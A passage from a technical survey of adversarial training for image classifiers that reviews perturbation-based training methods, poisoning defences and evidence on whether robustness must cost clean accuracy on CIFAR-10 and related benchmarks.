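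To check that the copies are easy, they joined each image of a car or truck to its easy copy and trained a new network to tell cars from trucks. Accuracy stayed at 99% when they replaced the original half of each joined image with noise, but fell to 0% when they replaced the easy half. The network had evidently learned to rely on the easy half. The 0% is odd, though, because guessing between two classes would give about 50%.

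On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with easy copies reached 93.81% clean accuracy, compared with 93.62% for AdvProp. Under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, robust accuracy was 43.75% with easy copies and 43.12% with AdvProp. These differences are small, and the tables include no ordinarily trained network for comparison.

The robustness results are also inconsistent. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, the network trained on easy copies had 77.19% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 30.08% under PGD with 100 steps. AutoAttack includes a version of PGD and should not be so much weaker, so either one test failed or the two measured the radius differently. Until someone resolves this, the results are weak evidence of whether training on easy copies improves robustness.

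### When easier training data weakens a network

The car and truck experiment also suggests a danger, because a network may come to depend on a signal that disappears after training. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, turned this into an attack on adversarial training itself. The attacker changes the training images once, before training begins, by minimizing the loss of a separate network:

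$$\min_{\|p\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(f_{\text{craft}}(x + p), y)$$

The perturbation $p$ is called hypocritical because it makes the image seem easier while harming the network that learns from it. The labels stay correct. An organization might add such perturbations to a dataset before releasing it, to stop competitors from training a robust model on it.

Tao and colleagues explain the harm with a simple model in which the correct label $y$ is either 1 or −1. One strong feature has a mean of $y$, and many weak features each have a mean of only $\eta y$. Together the weak features predict the label well, but a small perturbation can reverse them all, so they are called non-robust.

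Suppose η is 0.1 and ε is 0.2. For an example with label 1, an attack can shift each weak feature's mean from 0.1 to −0.1, but it can lower the strong feature's mean only from 1 to 0.8. Standard adversarial training on unaltered data therefore ignores the weak features. A hypocritical perturbation raises the means in the training data to 0.3 and 1.2. An attack of size 0.2 then lowers them back to 0.1 and 1.0, their values in clean data. The best linear classifier under this attack is therefore the one ordinary training would find, which uses all the weak features. Test images don't contain the added signal, so an attack of the same size makes their weak features indicate the wrong class on average.

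The perturbation does damage by strengthening features that an attacker can reverse. If it had strengthened only the strong feature, the weak features would still have means of 0.1 during training, and adversarial training would still discard them. Perturbing the training images in the adversarial direction is also harmless in this model, because it further weakens the unreliable features.

The experiments on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this explanation. Tao and colleagues perturbed every training image by up to 8/255, then trained a ResNet-18 on the perturbed images with standard adversarial training. The last row shows the effect of a larger training radius.

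| Training images | Training radius | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD-20 | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 8/255 | 82.17% | 50.63% | 46.99% |
| Hypocritical | 8/255 | 88.07% | 37.61% | 35.44% |
| Hypocritical | 14/255 | 80.00% | 52.92% | 48.63% |

At the usual radius, clean accuracy rose by 5.9 points while AutoAttack accuracy fell by 11.6. A developer who checked only clean accuracy would think the altered data had improved the network. The pattern was the same on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose from 56.15% to 62.22% and AutoAttack accuracy fell from 24.30% to 18.74%.

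The most harmful perturbations were crafted with a network that Tao and colleagues had trained adversarially at a small radius of 2/255. Its weak features can withstand small attacks but not attacks of 8/255, so strengthening them does the most damage. Perturbations made with a ResNet-18 also harmed other architectures, lowering the PGD-20 accuracy of a WRN-28-10 from 53.91% to 41.07%.

The attack needs control over most of the data. When 40% of the training images were unaltered, PGD-20 accuracy recovered to 46.98%. When 80% were unaltered, it reached 50.56%, almost the same as with fully clean data.

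A larger training radius counters the attack because it cancels the added signal. In the simple model, the radius has to increase from ε to ε + η, or from 0.2 to 0.3 in the example. A radius of 2ε is enough for any dataset, because every point within ε of an original image lies within 2ε of its altered version. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 14/255 worked best for standard adversarial training, though clean accuracy fell to 80.00%.

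Tao and colleagues did not test FAT. It can train at large radii, but its early-stopped attacks would probably cancel less of the added signal than full attacks do.

### Squeezing the predictions together

Training on easier images can improve robustness if the network learns not to respond to the perturbations that made them easier. Li, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Squeeze Training for Adversarial Robustness*, call such images collaborative examples. They found that an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 had an average loss of about 0.2 on clean CIFAR-10 test images, and that small perturbations could reduce it almost to zero. Lowering the loss this way was harder with adversarially trained networks, whose loss varies less across the allowed perturbations.

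Li and colleagues first trained a network with cross-entropy on the clean image and a KL penalty on the difference between its predictions for the clean and collaborative images. Although training included no adversarial examples, robust accuracy under PGD was well above the roughly 0% of ordinary training. It was still below that of TRADES, and robust overfitting appeared to be worse.

The linear classifier suggests why training on collaborative examples can improve robustness. Moving each pixel by ε in the helpful direction changes the score by the same amount as moving it in the harmful direction, so a penalty on the helpful change also limits the harmful one. A deep network can respond differently in the two directions, which may be why collaborative examples alone protect less than adversarial ones.

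Squeeze training uses both. It searches the ball for an easier image $x'$ and a harder one $x''$ whose predictions differ as much as possible, and minimizes

$$\ell(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{x',\, x'' \in \mathcal{B}_\epsilon[x]} \ell_{\text{reg}}(f(x'), f(x''))$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad p_y(x') \ge p_y(x) \ge p_y(x'')$$

Here $\ell_{\text{reg}}$ is the average of the KL divergences in the two directions. The constraint ensures that the pair contains one easier and one harder image, whereas TRADES compares a single perturbed image with the clean one. For the image with a score of 1.0 in the linear example, the averaged divergence is 0.38 between the clean image and the worst attack, but 1.13 between the two extremes. Squeeze training therefore penalizes unstable predictions much more than TRADES does.

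TRADES already trains on some collaborative examples unintentionally, because its search for perturbations doesn't use the correct label. Li and colleagues found that fewer than half of the images became collaborative examples, and that the share fell as training went on.

The squeeze training experiments used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. They also varied the number of attack steps because squeeze training has to find two perturbed images.

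| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.78% | 47.63% |
| TRADES | 82.41% | 49.37% |
| TRADES, twice the steps | 81.57% | 49.76% |
| Squeeze training | 83.10% | 50.50% |
| Squeeze training, half the steps | 84.37% | 49.52% |

Squeeze training with half the steps takes roughly as much computation as ordinary TRADES and gives 2.0 points more clean accuracy with nearly the same robustness. With the full number of steps, it beats TRADES by 0.7 points on clean images and 1.1 under AutoAttack. It also beats TRADES on both measures on CIFAR-100 and SVHN. Testing with AutoAttack makes these gains more credible than those of the easy copies. Li and colleagues averaged seven runs for the main comparison.

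The advantage was smaller on a WRN-34-10, where squeeze training reached 84.92% clean accuracy and 53.54% under AutoAttack, compared with 84.80% and 52.94% for TRADES. FAT's RobustBench entry, on the same architecture, is within half a point of squeeze training on both measures, and the TRADES model that Pang and colleagues retrained is better than either. The training settings differ, so these results don't rank the methods, but they show that careful tuning can improve results at least as much as squeeze training did.

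Squeeze training can also be combined with other improvements, such as robust self-training (RST), which adds 500,000 unlabelled images and labels them with another network's predictions. On a WRN-28-10, adding squeeze training raised RST's clean accuracy from 89.66% to 90.40% and its AutoAttack accuracy from 59.54% to 60.75%.

### Choosing a direction for each image

Squeeze training perturbs every image in both directions. Zhou, Yang and Wu (2023), in *Combining Adversaries with Anti-adversaries in Training*, argue that some images should get mainly adversarial perturbations and others mainly loss-lowering ones, which they call anti-adversarial. For each image, their method (CAAT) minimizes

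$$a_x\left[\ell(f(x), y) + \lambda\,\ell(f(x), f(x_{\text{adv}}))\right] + b_x\,\ell(f(x_{\text{anti}}), y)$$

The weights $a_x$ and $b_x$ add up to 1. A small second network sets them from six measurements, including the image's loss, its margin and how common its class is. This network learns from 300 correctly labelled images per class, which show whether the weights it set improved the classifier.

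The theory behind CAAT uses a linear classifier and two classes, one of which is harder because it is more spread out. Adversarial training with the same radius for both classes increases the gap between their error rates. Attacking only the hard class moves its examples towards the boundary, so the classifier shifts the boundary towards the easy class. Moving the easy class's examples away from the boundary at the same time allows a larger shift. The shift reduces errors on the hard class but increases them on the easy one.

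Mislabelled images are another reason to use anti-adversarial perturbations. If a picture of a deer is labelled "bird", an attack makes it look even less like a bird, and the network has to distort its decision boundary further to fit the label. An anti-adversarial perturbation makes the image easier to fit, so the image has less influence on the weights. In the experiments, CAAT applied anti-adversarial perturbations to most mislabelled images.

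Zhou and colleagues report very large gains on CIFAR-10 with a PreActResNet-18. They took the figures for standard training and TRADES from an earlier paper that used the same settings. Robust accuracy here is accuracy under a ten-step attack.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ten-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.5% | 43.6% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 80.4% | 50.7% |
| CAAT, radius set for each class | 86.1% | 70.7% |
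| CAAT, radius set for each image | 85.4% | 71.4% |

With 20% of the labels changed to another class, CAAT still had 85.4% clean accuracy and 71.5% robust accuracy. When some classes had up to ten times as many images as others, the figures were 84.2% and 70.0%.

These robust accuracies are hard to believe. With a small network and a weaker test, CAAT comes within about 3 points of the much larger network at the top of RobustBench. Corrupting a fifth of the labels also did not reduce robustness at all, which is strange. Zhou and colleagues report no AutoAttack results in the main paper, so gradient masking is a real possibility.

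An ablation by Zhou and colleagues links the jump to the anti-adversaries. Using only adversarial perturbations with varying radii gave 48.1% robust accuracy, while allowing both adversarial and anti-adversarial perturbations at a fixed radius gave 71.3%. The anti-adversarial term has the same form as the loss that rewards large weights in a linear classifier. Large weights increase the logits, and large logits are a known cause of gradient masking. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether gradient masking explains the gain, but rescaling the logits or running AutoAttack would show whether the gain is real.

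### Friendly noise against poisoned data

In a targeted poisoning attack, someone alters a small share of the training images so that the finished network mislabels one chosen test image. The altered images look normal and keep their correct labels. Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, defend against this by adding noise to every training image:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \zeta} \mathrm{KL}\left(f(x + \delta)\,\|\,f(x)\right) - \lambda\|\delta\|_2$$

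The first term keeps the prediction the same, and the second rewards larger noise. This perturbation does not strictly make an image easier, because the objective does not use the label and is designed to leave the prediction unchanged. It is friendly only in that it should not reduce clean accuracy.

Poisoned images work only if they change the network's weights in almost the same way as training on the chosen test image with the wrong label would. The defence relies on the fact that even a small extra change to the images can spoil this match. Liu and colleagues compute the friendly noise once, after five epochs, and add fresh random noise at every training step so that an attacker cannot plan for it.

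Tests of the defence used 20 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. In each, an attack called Gradient Matching had altered 1% of the images by up to 16/255. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 75% of cases and the ResNet-18 had 93.50% clean accuracy. With friendly and random noise, the attack never succeeded, clean accuracy was 91.52%, and training took 37 minutes. A defence based on adversarial training stopped the attack equally well, but it took four and a half hours to train and had 91.29% clean accuracy.

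It is less clear that the friendly noise is necessary. When it was used alone, 10% of the attacks still succeeded. Uniform random noise alone stopped all of them and kept 91.61% clean accuracy, slightly more than the combined defence. Other kinds of random noise lowered clean accuracy by about 2 points more when used alone, so adding friendly noise helped in those cases. The test used only 20 datasets, so one successful attack changes the success rate by 5 points.

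The defence was weaker against other attacks. Sleeper Agent makes a network misclassify any image that carries a hidden trigger pattern, and the defence cut its success rate from 83.48% to 21.52%. The rate was about 31% when the attackers included similar noise in their calculations, but the difference from 21.52% was within the uncertainty of the test. Against Bullseye Polytope, which targets networks that reuse pretrained layers, the defence cut the success rate from 100% to 35% but lowered clean accuracy from 92.13% to 79.35%.

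## Whether robustness must cost clean accuracy

Early-stopped attacks and methods that adjust the margin for each image both recover a few points of clean accuracy, but the resulting networks still make more mistakes on ordinary photographs than networks trained without attacks. Researchers disagree about whether this remaining gap comes from the classification task itself or from current training methods. If the task causes it, a milder training attack can only change the balance between clean and robust accuracy, whereas better training methods could raise both if current methods are the cause.

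### A task in which the two goals conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each example has $d + 1$ features:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

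With $p = 0.95$, the first feature matches the label 95% of the time. The other features are weak and useful only together, as in Tao and colleagues' model. Each is normally distributed with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1. If $\eta$ is at least $3/\sqrt{d}$, a classifier that averages the weak features is right on more than 99% of examples. With 10,000 weak features, $\eta = 0.03$ is enough.

Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 2η, which is 0.06 here. This change is far too small to turn the first feature from 1 into −1, but it can move the mean of every weak feature from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$. Under this attack, the averaging classifier is right less than 1% of the time.

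Tsipras and colleagues proved that every accurate classifier has this problem. If clean accuracy is at least $1 - \delta$, robust accuracy against this attacker is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p = 0.95$, the fraction is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the first feature has 95% clean and 95% robust accuracy.

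The factor of 19 comes from examples whose first feature is +1 while the weak features point to −1. Without an attack, these are the 5% of −1 examples whose first feature is wrong. But an attacker can create the same combination from the 95% of +1 examples whose first feature is right. The classifier can't distinguish the two groups, so it must misclassify one of them. Since the attacked group is 19 times as large, each point of clean accuracy given up can add at most 19 points of robust accuracy. More training data would not help, because even a classifier based on the exact distribution would have the same tradeoff.

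Tsipras and colleagues call the first feature robust and the weak ones non-robust. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) credits Ilyas and colleagues with extending this idea into a general explanation of the trade-off. In that explanation, networks rely on patterns that help predict the label but change under small perturbations. Adversarial training stops the network from using these patterns, so clean accuracy falls.

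Linear classifiers on MNIST behaved this way. Ordinary training gave some weight even to features only weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave them none. Tsipras and colleagues also got a robust classifier without any attack, by ordinary training on the well-correlated features alone. As they added weaker features, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell.

People are an obvious counterexample to the claim that robustness must lower clean accuracy, since they recognise objects accurately and small perturbations don't fool them. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below networks on some benchmarks, possibly because they ignore non-robust features. They also make the weaker claim that even if an accurate and robust classifier exists for some task, today's networks may get part of their accuracy from non-robust features and lose it when training stops them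 from using those features.

### Whether the attack changes the correct label

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attack in this construction does not produce proper adversarial examples. An example with label +1 can have −1 as its first feature. After the attack reverses the weak features too, all the features point to −1, so −1 would be the sensible answer.

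The objection also applies to most of the other attacked examples. Suppose the first feature is still +1, which favours the label +1 by 19 to 1. With η = $3/\sqrt{d}$, the reversed weak features typically favour −1 by a factor of $e^{18}$, or about 66 million. An observer who knew the distribution would therefore consider −1 more than three million times as likely as +1. The attack thus breaks the usual requirement that the correct label stay the same throughout the ball.

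The theorem still holds for robust accuracy as benchmarks measure it, where the original label counts as correct. But it applies to photographs only if a change of 8/255 can make a picture of a bird more likely to be a deer, and people still see a bird in such pictures.

### Distances between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether real images come close enough together for such a conflict. For each training and test image, they found the nearest training image of a different class under the ℓ∞ norm. The table gives the smallest distance in each dataset, excluding a handful of duplicated or very noisy training images in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. Restricted ImageNet contains a subset of the ImageNet classes.

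| Dataset | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training to training | Usual radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

Every distance is more than twice the usual radius, so the balls around images of different classes do not overlap. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues then proved that if all classes are at least $2r$ apart, some classifier has perfect clean accuracy and perfect robust accuracy at radius $r$. This classifier computes the distance from the image to each class and picks the nearest class. In CIFAR-10, an unperturbed image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 0.212 from any other. A perturbation of 0.031 changes each distance by at most 0.031, so the perturbed image is at most 0.031 from its own class and at least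 0.181 from any other, and the classifier still picks the correct class.

The task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed has no such separation because its features are normally distributed, so they can take any value and the classes overlap. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification.

Their measurements also rule out one version of the cross-over explanation for FAT. An attack with a radius of 0.031 moves a CIFAR-10 training image at most 15% of the way to the nearest image of another class, and two attacked images from different classes stay at least 0.15 apart. The perturbation balls around images of different classes cannot overlap until the radius passes 0.106 on CIFAR-10 and 0.047 on SVHN. Yet in the experiments of Zhang, Xu and colleagues, standard adversarial training already failed above about 0.06 on CIFAR-10 and 0.03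 on SVHN. Overlap in pixel space can't have caused that failure, so any cross-over must occur in the network's hidden layers.

But separation is a weak property. The ℓ∞ distance depends only on the pixel that differs most, so two photographs of birds may be as far apart as a photograph of a bird and one of a deer. The classifier in the proof also depends on the distance to every possible image of a class, including images nobody has collected. The proof shows that a good classifier exists but gives no way to learn it from 50,000 photographs.

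Networks can be both accurate and robust on the images they were trained on, but accuracy and robustness both fall on new images. On CIFAR-10, a network with standard adversarial training correctly classified 99.84% of clean training images and about 93% of them under PGD with ten steps. On test images, the figures were 83.51% and 43.51%. An ordinarily trained network's clean accuracy fell less, from 100% on training images to 93.81% on test images.

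Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, narrowed this gap. On SVHN, it raised the clean accuracy of TRADES with β = 3 from 91.85% to 94.10% and its accuracy under ten-step PGD from 54.37% to 62.41%. An ordinary network with dropout reached 96.66% on clean images. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised the clean accuracy of TRADES with β = 6 by only 0.2 points, from 84.46% to 84.69%, but raised its PGD accuracy from 48.58% to 52.32%.

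These results are evidence against the claim that the task makes a loss of clean accuracy unavoidable. They don't rule out the weaker claim, because a network could memorise its training images robustly and still need non-robust features to recognise new ones.

### Too little data

Limited data can make robustness and clean accuracy conflict even when a perfect classifier exists. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) proved this for linear regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. Adding perturbed examples to the training data can raise the error on clean examples, even though every perturbed example has the correct output and the best model has no clean or robust error.

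Suppose, for example, that the correct output is the sum of three features, and the learner chooses the smallest weights that fit its data. From the single example (1, 1, 0), with output 2, it learns the weights (1, 1, 0). If we add a perturbed copy, (1, 2, −1), whose correct output is still 2, the smallest weights that fit both are (4/3, 2/3, 2/3). The perturbation no longer changes the model's output, but the first weight, which was correct, is now wrong. If the features vary independently around zero, with variance 10 for the first and 1 for the others, the mean squared error rises from 1 to 1.33. One more linearly independent example would give the learner the correct weights and remove the conflict between robustness and accuracy.

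Raghunathan and colleagues recommend robust self-training, the method that Li and colleagues combined with squeeze training. An ordinary model labels the additional inputs, so the robust model has to agree with it on typical inputs. They proved that this improves robustness without raising clean error in linear regression without noise. On CIFAR-10, it reduced both clean and robust error, for rotations and ℓ∞ perturbations. In a toy problem in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), the gap in clean error between robust and ordinary models shrank as the training set grew, and robust self-training removed most of the gap.

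*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the difficulty to learning robust classifiers that work on new data. It uses networks whose outputs can change no faster than their inputs. For such networks, one can calculate a guaranteed lower bound on robust accuracy, so the evidence does not depend on the strength of an attack.

Tsipras and colleagues found a seemingly opposite pattern. Adversarial training gave higher clean accuracy than ordinary training when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST, but lower clean accuracy when there were more. One possible explanation is that ordinary training works so badly with few images that the attacks help by serving as extra training examples. Their datasets also went no higher than the usual size, so the experiment can't show what happens with many times more images.

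When data is scarce, adversarial training can lower even robust accuracy. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, proved this for a linear classifier with fewer training examples than features. One feature determines the label, with a value of $r/2$ for one class and $-r/2$ for the other, and the rest are noise. The attack changes only the informative feature, moving it towards the boundary by the training radius $\epsilon$, so during training the classes are $r - 2\epsilon$ apart instead of $r$. The classifier then relies more on noise that happens to separate the few training examples. With $r = 12$ and $\epsilon = 4.5$, the weight of the informative feature relative to the noise falls to a quarter of its value under standard training. Attacks on that feature then change fewer predictions, but the classifier makes so many more mistakes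 on clean inputs that robust accuracy falls too. Any increase in the training radius lowers robust accuracy further.

Clarysse and colleagues saw the same effect on small subsets of CIFAR-10 when the attack placed a black square of 2 × 2 pixels on the image. With more images, adversarial training again did better than ordinary training. Their result concerns attacks that visibly remove information about the object, such as masks, motion blur and darkening. An ℓ∞ perturbation may remove little of that information. On the full CIFAR-10 dataset, adversarial training clearly raises robust accuracy at 8/255.

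### A different definition of robustness

*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) traces part of the conflict to the usual measure of robust error, under which a model should give the same answer everywhere in the ball. Suppose an unclear photograph shows a bird with probability 0.8, and a slightly changed version shows one with probability 0.7. A model that reports both probabilities correctly is penalized on the changed version, because its prediction there is still compared with 0.8. The correct model is therefore not optimal by this measure. The paper proposes self-consistent robust error (SCORE), which instead compares the prediction with the true probabilities at the perturbed image and so makes the correct model optimal.

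This removes an inconsistency, but the practical gains have been small. Croce and colleagues list a WRN-28-10 trained with SCORE at 88.61% clean accuracy and 61.04% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. An earlier model by Rebuffi and colleagues with the same architecture has 87.33% and 60.73%, and both were trained with generated images. On the larger WRN-70-16, SCORE has higher clean accuracy (89.01% compared with 88.54%) but lower robust accuracy (63.35% compared with 64.20%). The training runs also differed in length. Standard tests still count a change of label as an error, so a new definition raises the scores only if it leads to better training.

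### Generated images and larger networks

The largest measured improvement comes from additional training images. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, generated these with a diffusion model, a network that produces images by gradually removing noise. For CIFAR-10, they used a diffusion model trained only on that dataset to generate five million images, and kept the 20% in each class that an ordinary classifier scored highest. They trained a WRN-28-10 with TRADES on a mixture of real and generated images, without increasing the number of training steps.

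| Generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.55% | 54.37% |
| 50,000 | 86.15% | 55.71% |
| 100,000 | 88.20% | 58.85% |
| 500,000 | 90.76% | 62.76% |
| 1 million | 91.13% | 63.35% |
| 50 million | 91.24% | 64.53% |

Adding generated images raised both clean and robust accuracy, so the network trained without them had not reached a limit set by the task. Robust overfitting also disappeared. With a million generated images, AutoAttack accuracy did not fall between the best checkpoint and the end of training, whereas without them it fell from 54.37% to 45.29%.

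The experiment supports the limited-data explanation, but the diffusion model was trained only on the original 50,000 photographs. Those photographs must therefore already have contained much of the information the robust network lacked, which adversarial training alone had failed to extract. Image quality also mattered. When Wang, Pang and colleagues stopped the diffusion process after five steps instead of 20, the images were much cruder, and the network reached only 88.92% clean accuracy and 57.78% accuracy under AutoAttack.

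With more data, favouring clean accuracy also sacrifices less robustness. With a million generated images, lowering the TRADES weight β from 5 to 2 raised clean accuracy from 91.12% to 92.46% and lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 63.35% to 62.32%. In the 2020 results without such images, lowering β reduced PGD-20 accuracy by about twice as many points as it raised clean accuracy.

Larger networks help mainly when they have enough training data. In the RobustBench table, a WRN-70-16 from 2020 trained on the original images alone has 85.29% clean accuracy and 57.14% robust accuracy. A smaller WRN-34-20 from the same paper has nearly the same results, 85.64% and 56.82%. With a million generated images, moving from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 raised clean accuracy from 91.12% to 91.98% and robust accuracy from 63.35% to 65.54%. Fifty million images and much longer training raised the WRN-70-16 to 93.25%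 and 70.69%.

In the May 2026 copy of the table, the top entry is an even larger network, a WRN-94-16 with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy is 3.0 points higher than that of the best plain WRN-70-16, but its clean accuracy is only 0.4 points higher, so at the top of the leaderboard, increasing network size now mostly improves robustness.

### Mixing an ordinary and a robust classifier

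Among strongly robust CIFAR-10 models, mixed classifiers have the highest clean accuracy. They run an ordinary network and a robust one on the same image and combine their outputs. Croce and colleagues list two, both made from a ResNet-152 and a WRN-70-16. One has 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy. The other, which uses an extra network to adjust the mixture, has 95.23% and 68.06%.

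To see why mixing can work, suppose a weighted average gives the robust network's probabilities a weight of 60% and the ordinary network's 40%. An attacker can make the ordinary network completely certain of a wrong class, which adds 0.4 to that class. The mixture still gives the right answer if the robust network's probability for the correct class exceeds its probability for the wrong one by more than 0.67, since 0.6 × 0.67 is about 0.4. On a clean image that the robust network gets wrong by a small margin, the ordinary network can correct the mistake. Mixing therefore works best when the robust network is much more confident in its correct predictions than in its wrong ones.

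The first mixture is 1.9 points more accurate on clean images than the best plain WRN-70-16 in the table, but 1.0 point less robust. It also runs two large networks on every image. Its clean accuracy of 95.19% is higher than the 94.78% of the ordinary WRN-28-10 on the leaderboard, but ordinary training can do much better than that network. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives 99.50% as the highest published clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

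### The cost with the architecture matched

It is fairer to compare each robust model with an ordinarily trained network of the same architecture. Bunzel did this for 184 of 186 RobustBench models, using the figure for a related architecture where none had been published for the exact one. The last two columns give the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Loss, all matches | Loss, exact matches |
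|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The exact matches are more reliable. For a WRN-70-16 on CIFAR-10, Bunzel substitutes the much smaller WRN-40-8, with 95.34% clean accuracy, although the exact figure for a WRN-28-10 is 96.0%. An ordinary WRN-70-16 would probably do better than its substitute, so the table understates the loss of clean accuracy for some of the largest models. On CIFAR-100, an error seems to overstate the loss. The most robust model there has 75.13% clean accuracy and 44.78% robust accuracy, and Bunzel puts its clean accuracy 20.21 points below its baseline. That implies a baseline of 95.34%, which is the WRN-40-8's figure on CIFAR-10. The loss of 14.0 points is the safer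 estimate, though it rests on only ten models.

About a quarter of the robust CIFAR models used extra training images, while the matched baselines mostly come from the original architecture papers and public code collections. An ordinary network trained on the same extra images might be more accurate than the matched baseline, so matching the architecture doesn't fully isolate the effect of adversarial training.

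The averages include many old models, and the loss of clean accuracy has shrunk over time. The mean clean accuracy of robust CIFAR-10 models under the ℓ∞ threat rose from 84.56% for models published in 2020 to 91.42% for those published in 2024. Among exact matches, the best is 2.2 points below its baseline. One ImageNet model exceeds its baseline by 0.4 points, but for some architectures Bunzel chose baselines from an older training recipe when better ones were available. On CIFAR-100, every model is at least 6.9 points below its baseline.

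Clean accuracy still falls sharply when a developer adversarially fine-tunes an existing network without generated images. Wang, Ding and Wang tested a vision transformer, ViT-B, before and after standard adversarial training at 8/255. Before adversarial training, its AutoAttack accuracy was zero on all three datasets.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Robust accuracy after, AutoAttack |
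|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.26% | 85.04% | 41.16% |
| CIFAR-100 | 86.10% | 64.14% | 22.58% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 80.94% | 58.82% | 14.92% |

They also tried changing only the weights with the largest gradients under attack, 3.6% of the total. On CIFAR-10, this gave slightly higher robust accuracy, 41.61%, but lower clean accuracy, 82.55%. Leaving most of the original network untouched did not preserve its accuracy on clean images.

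### How much the training attack can contribute

The comparisons below show how each change affects a CIFAR-10 model at 8/255. The early-stopping figures come from Pang and colleagues' controlled test. The mixing row compares two leaderboard entries, so it is only approximate.

| Change | Clean accuracy, points | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack, points |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stopped PGD instead of full PGD, WRN-34-10 | +2.2 to +2.7 | −2.0 to −2.8 |
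| One million generated images, WRN-28-10 | +6.6 | +9.0 |
| WRN-70-16 instead of WRN-28-10, with those images | +0.9 | +2.2 |
| Mixing with an ordinary network | +1.9 | −1.0 |

An ordinary WRN-34-10 has about 95.3% clean accuracy, while one that Pang and colleagues trained on full PGD had 86.07%. Early stopping closed roughly a quarter of that gap but reduced robustness. Using a million generated images closed more than half of the corresponding gap for the WRN-28-10 and also raised robustness. Mixing gains nearly as much clean accuracy as early stopping and loses less robustness, but every prediction takes more computation.

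The theories suggest why a milder attack achieves less. If clean accuracy depends partly on non-robust features, a milder attack lets the network keep some of them, and a strong test attack can then exploit them. If a shortage of data causes the tradeoff, a milder attack makes the network's task easier but gives it no new examples. Clarysse and colleagues' result suggests that making the task easier should matter most when data are scarce.

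None of these experiments combined early-stopped PGD with generated images, so the value of early stopping in a modern training run is unknown. The closest evidence comes from lowering β, which also makes training less demanding. With a million generated images, lowering β to 2 brought the WRN-28-10 to 92.46% clean accuracy, 3.5 points below the 96.0% of its ordinary counterpart.
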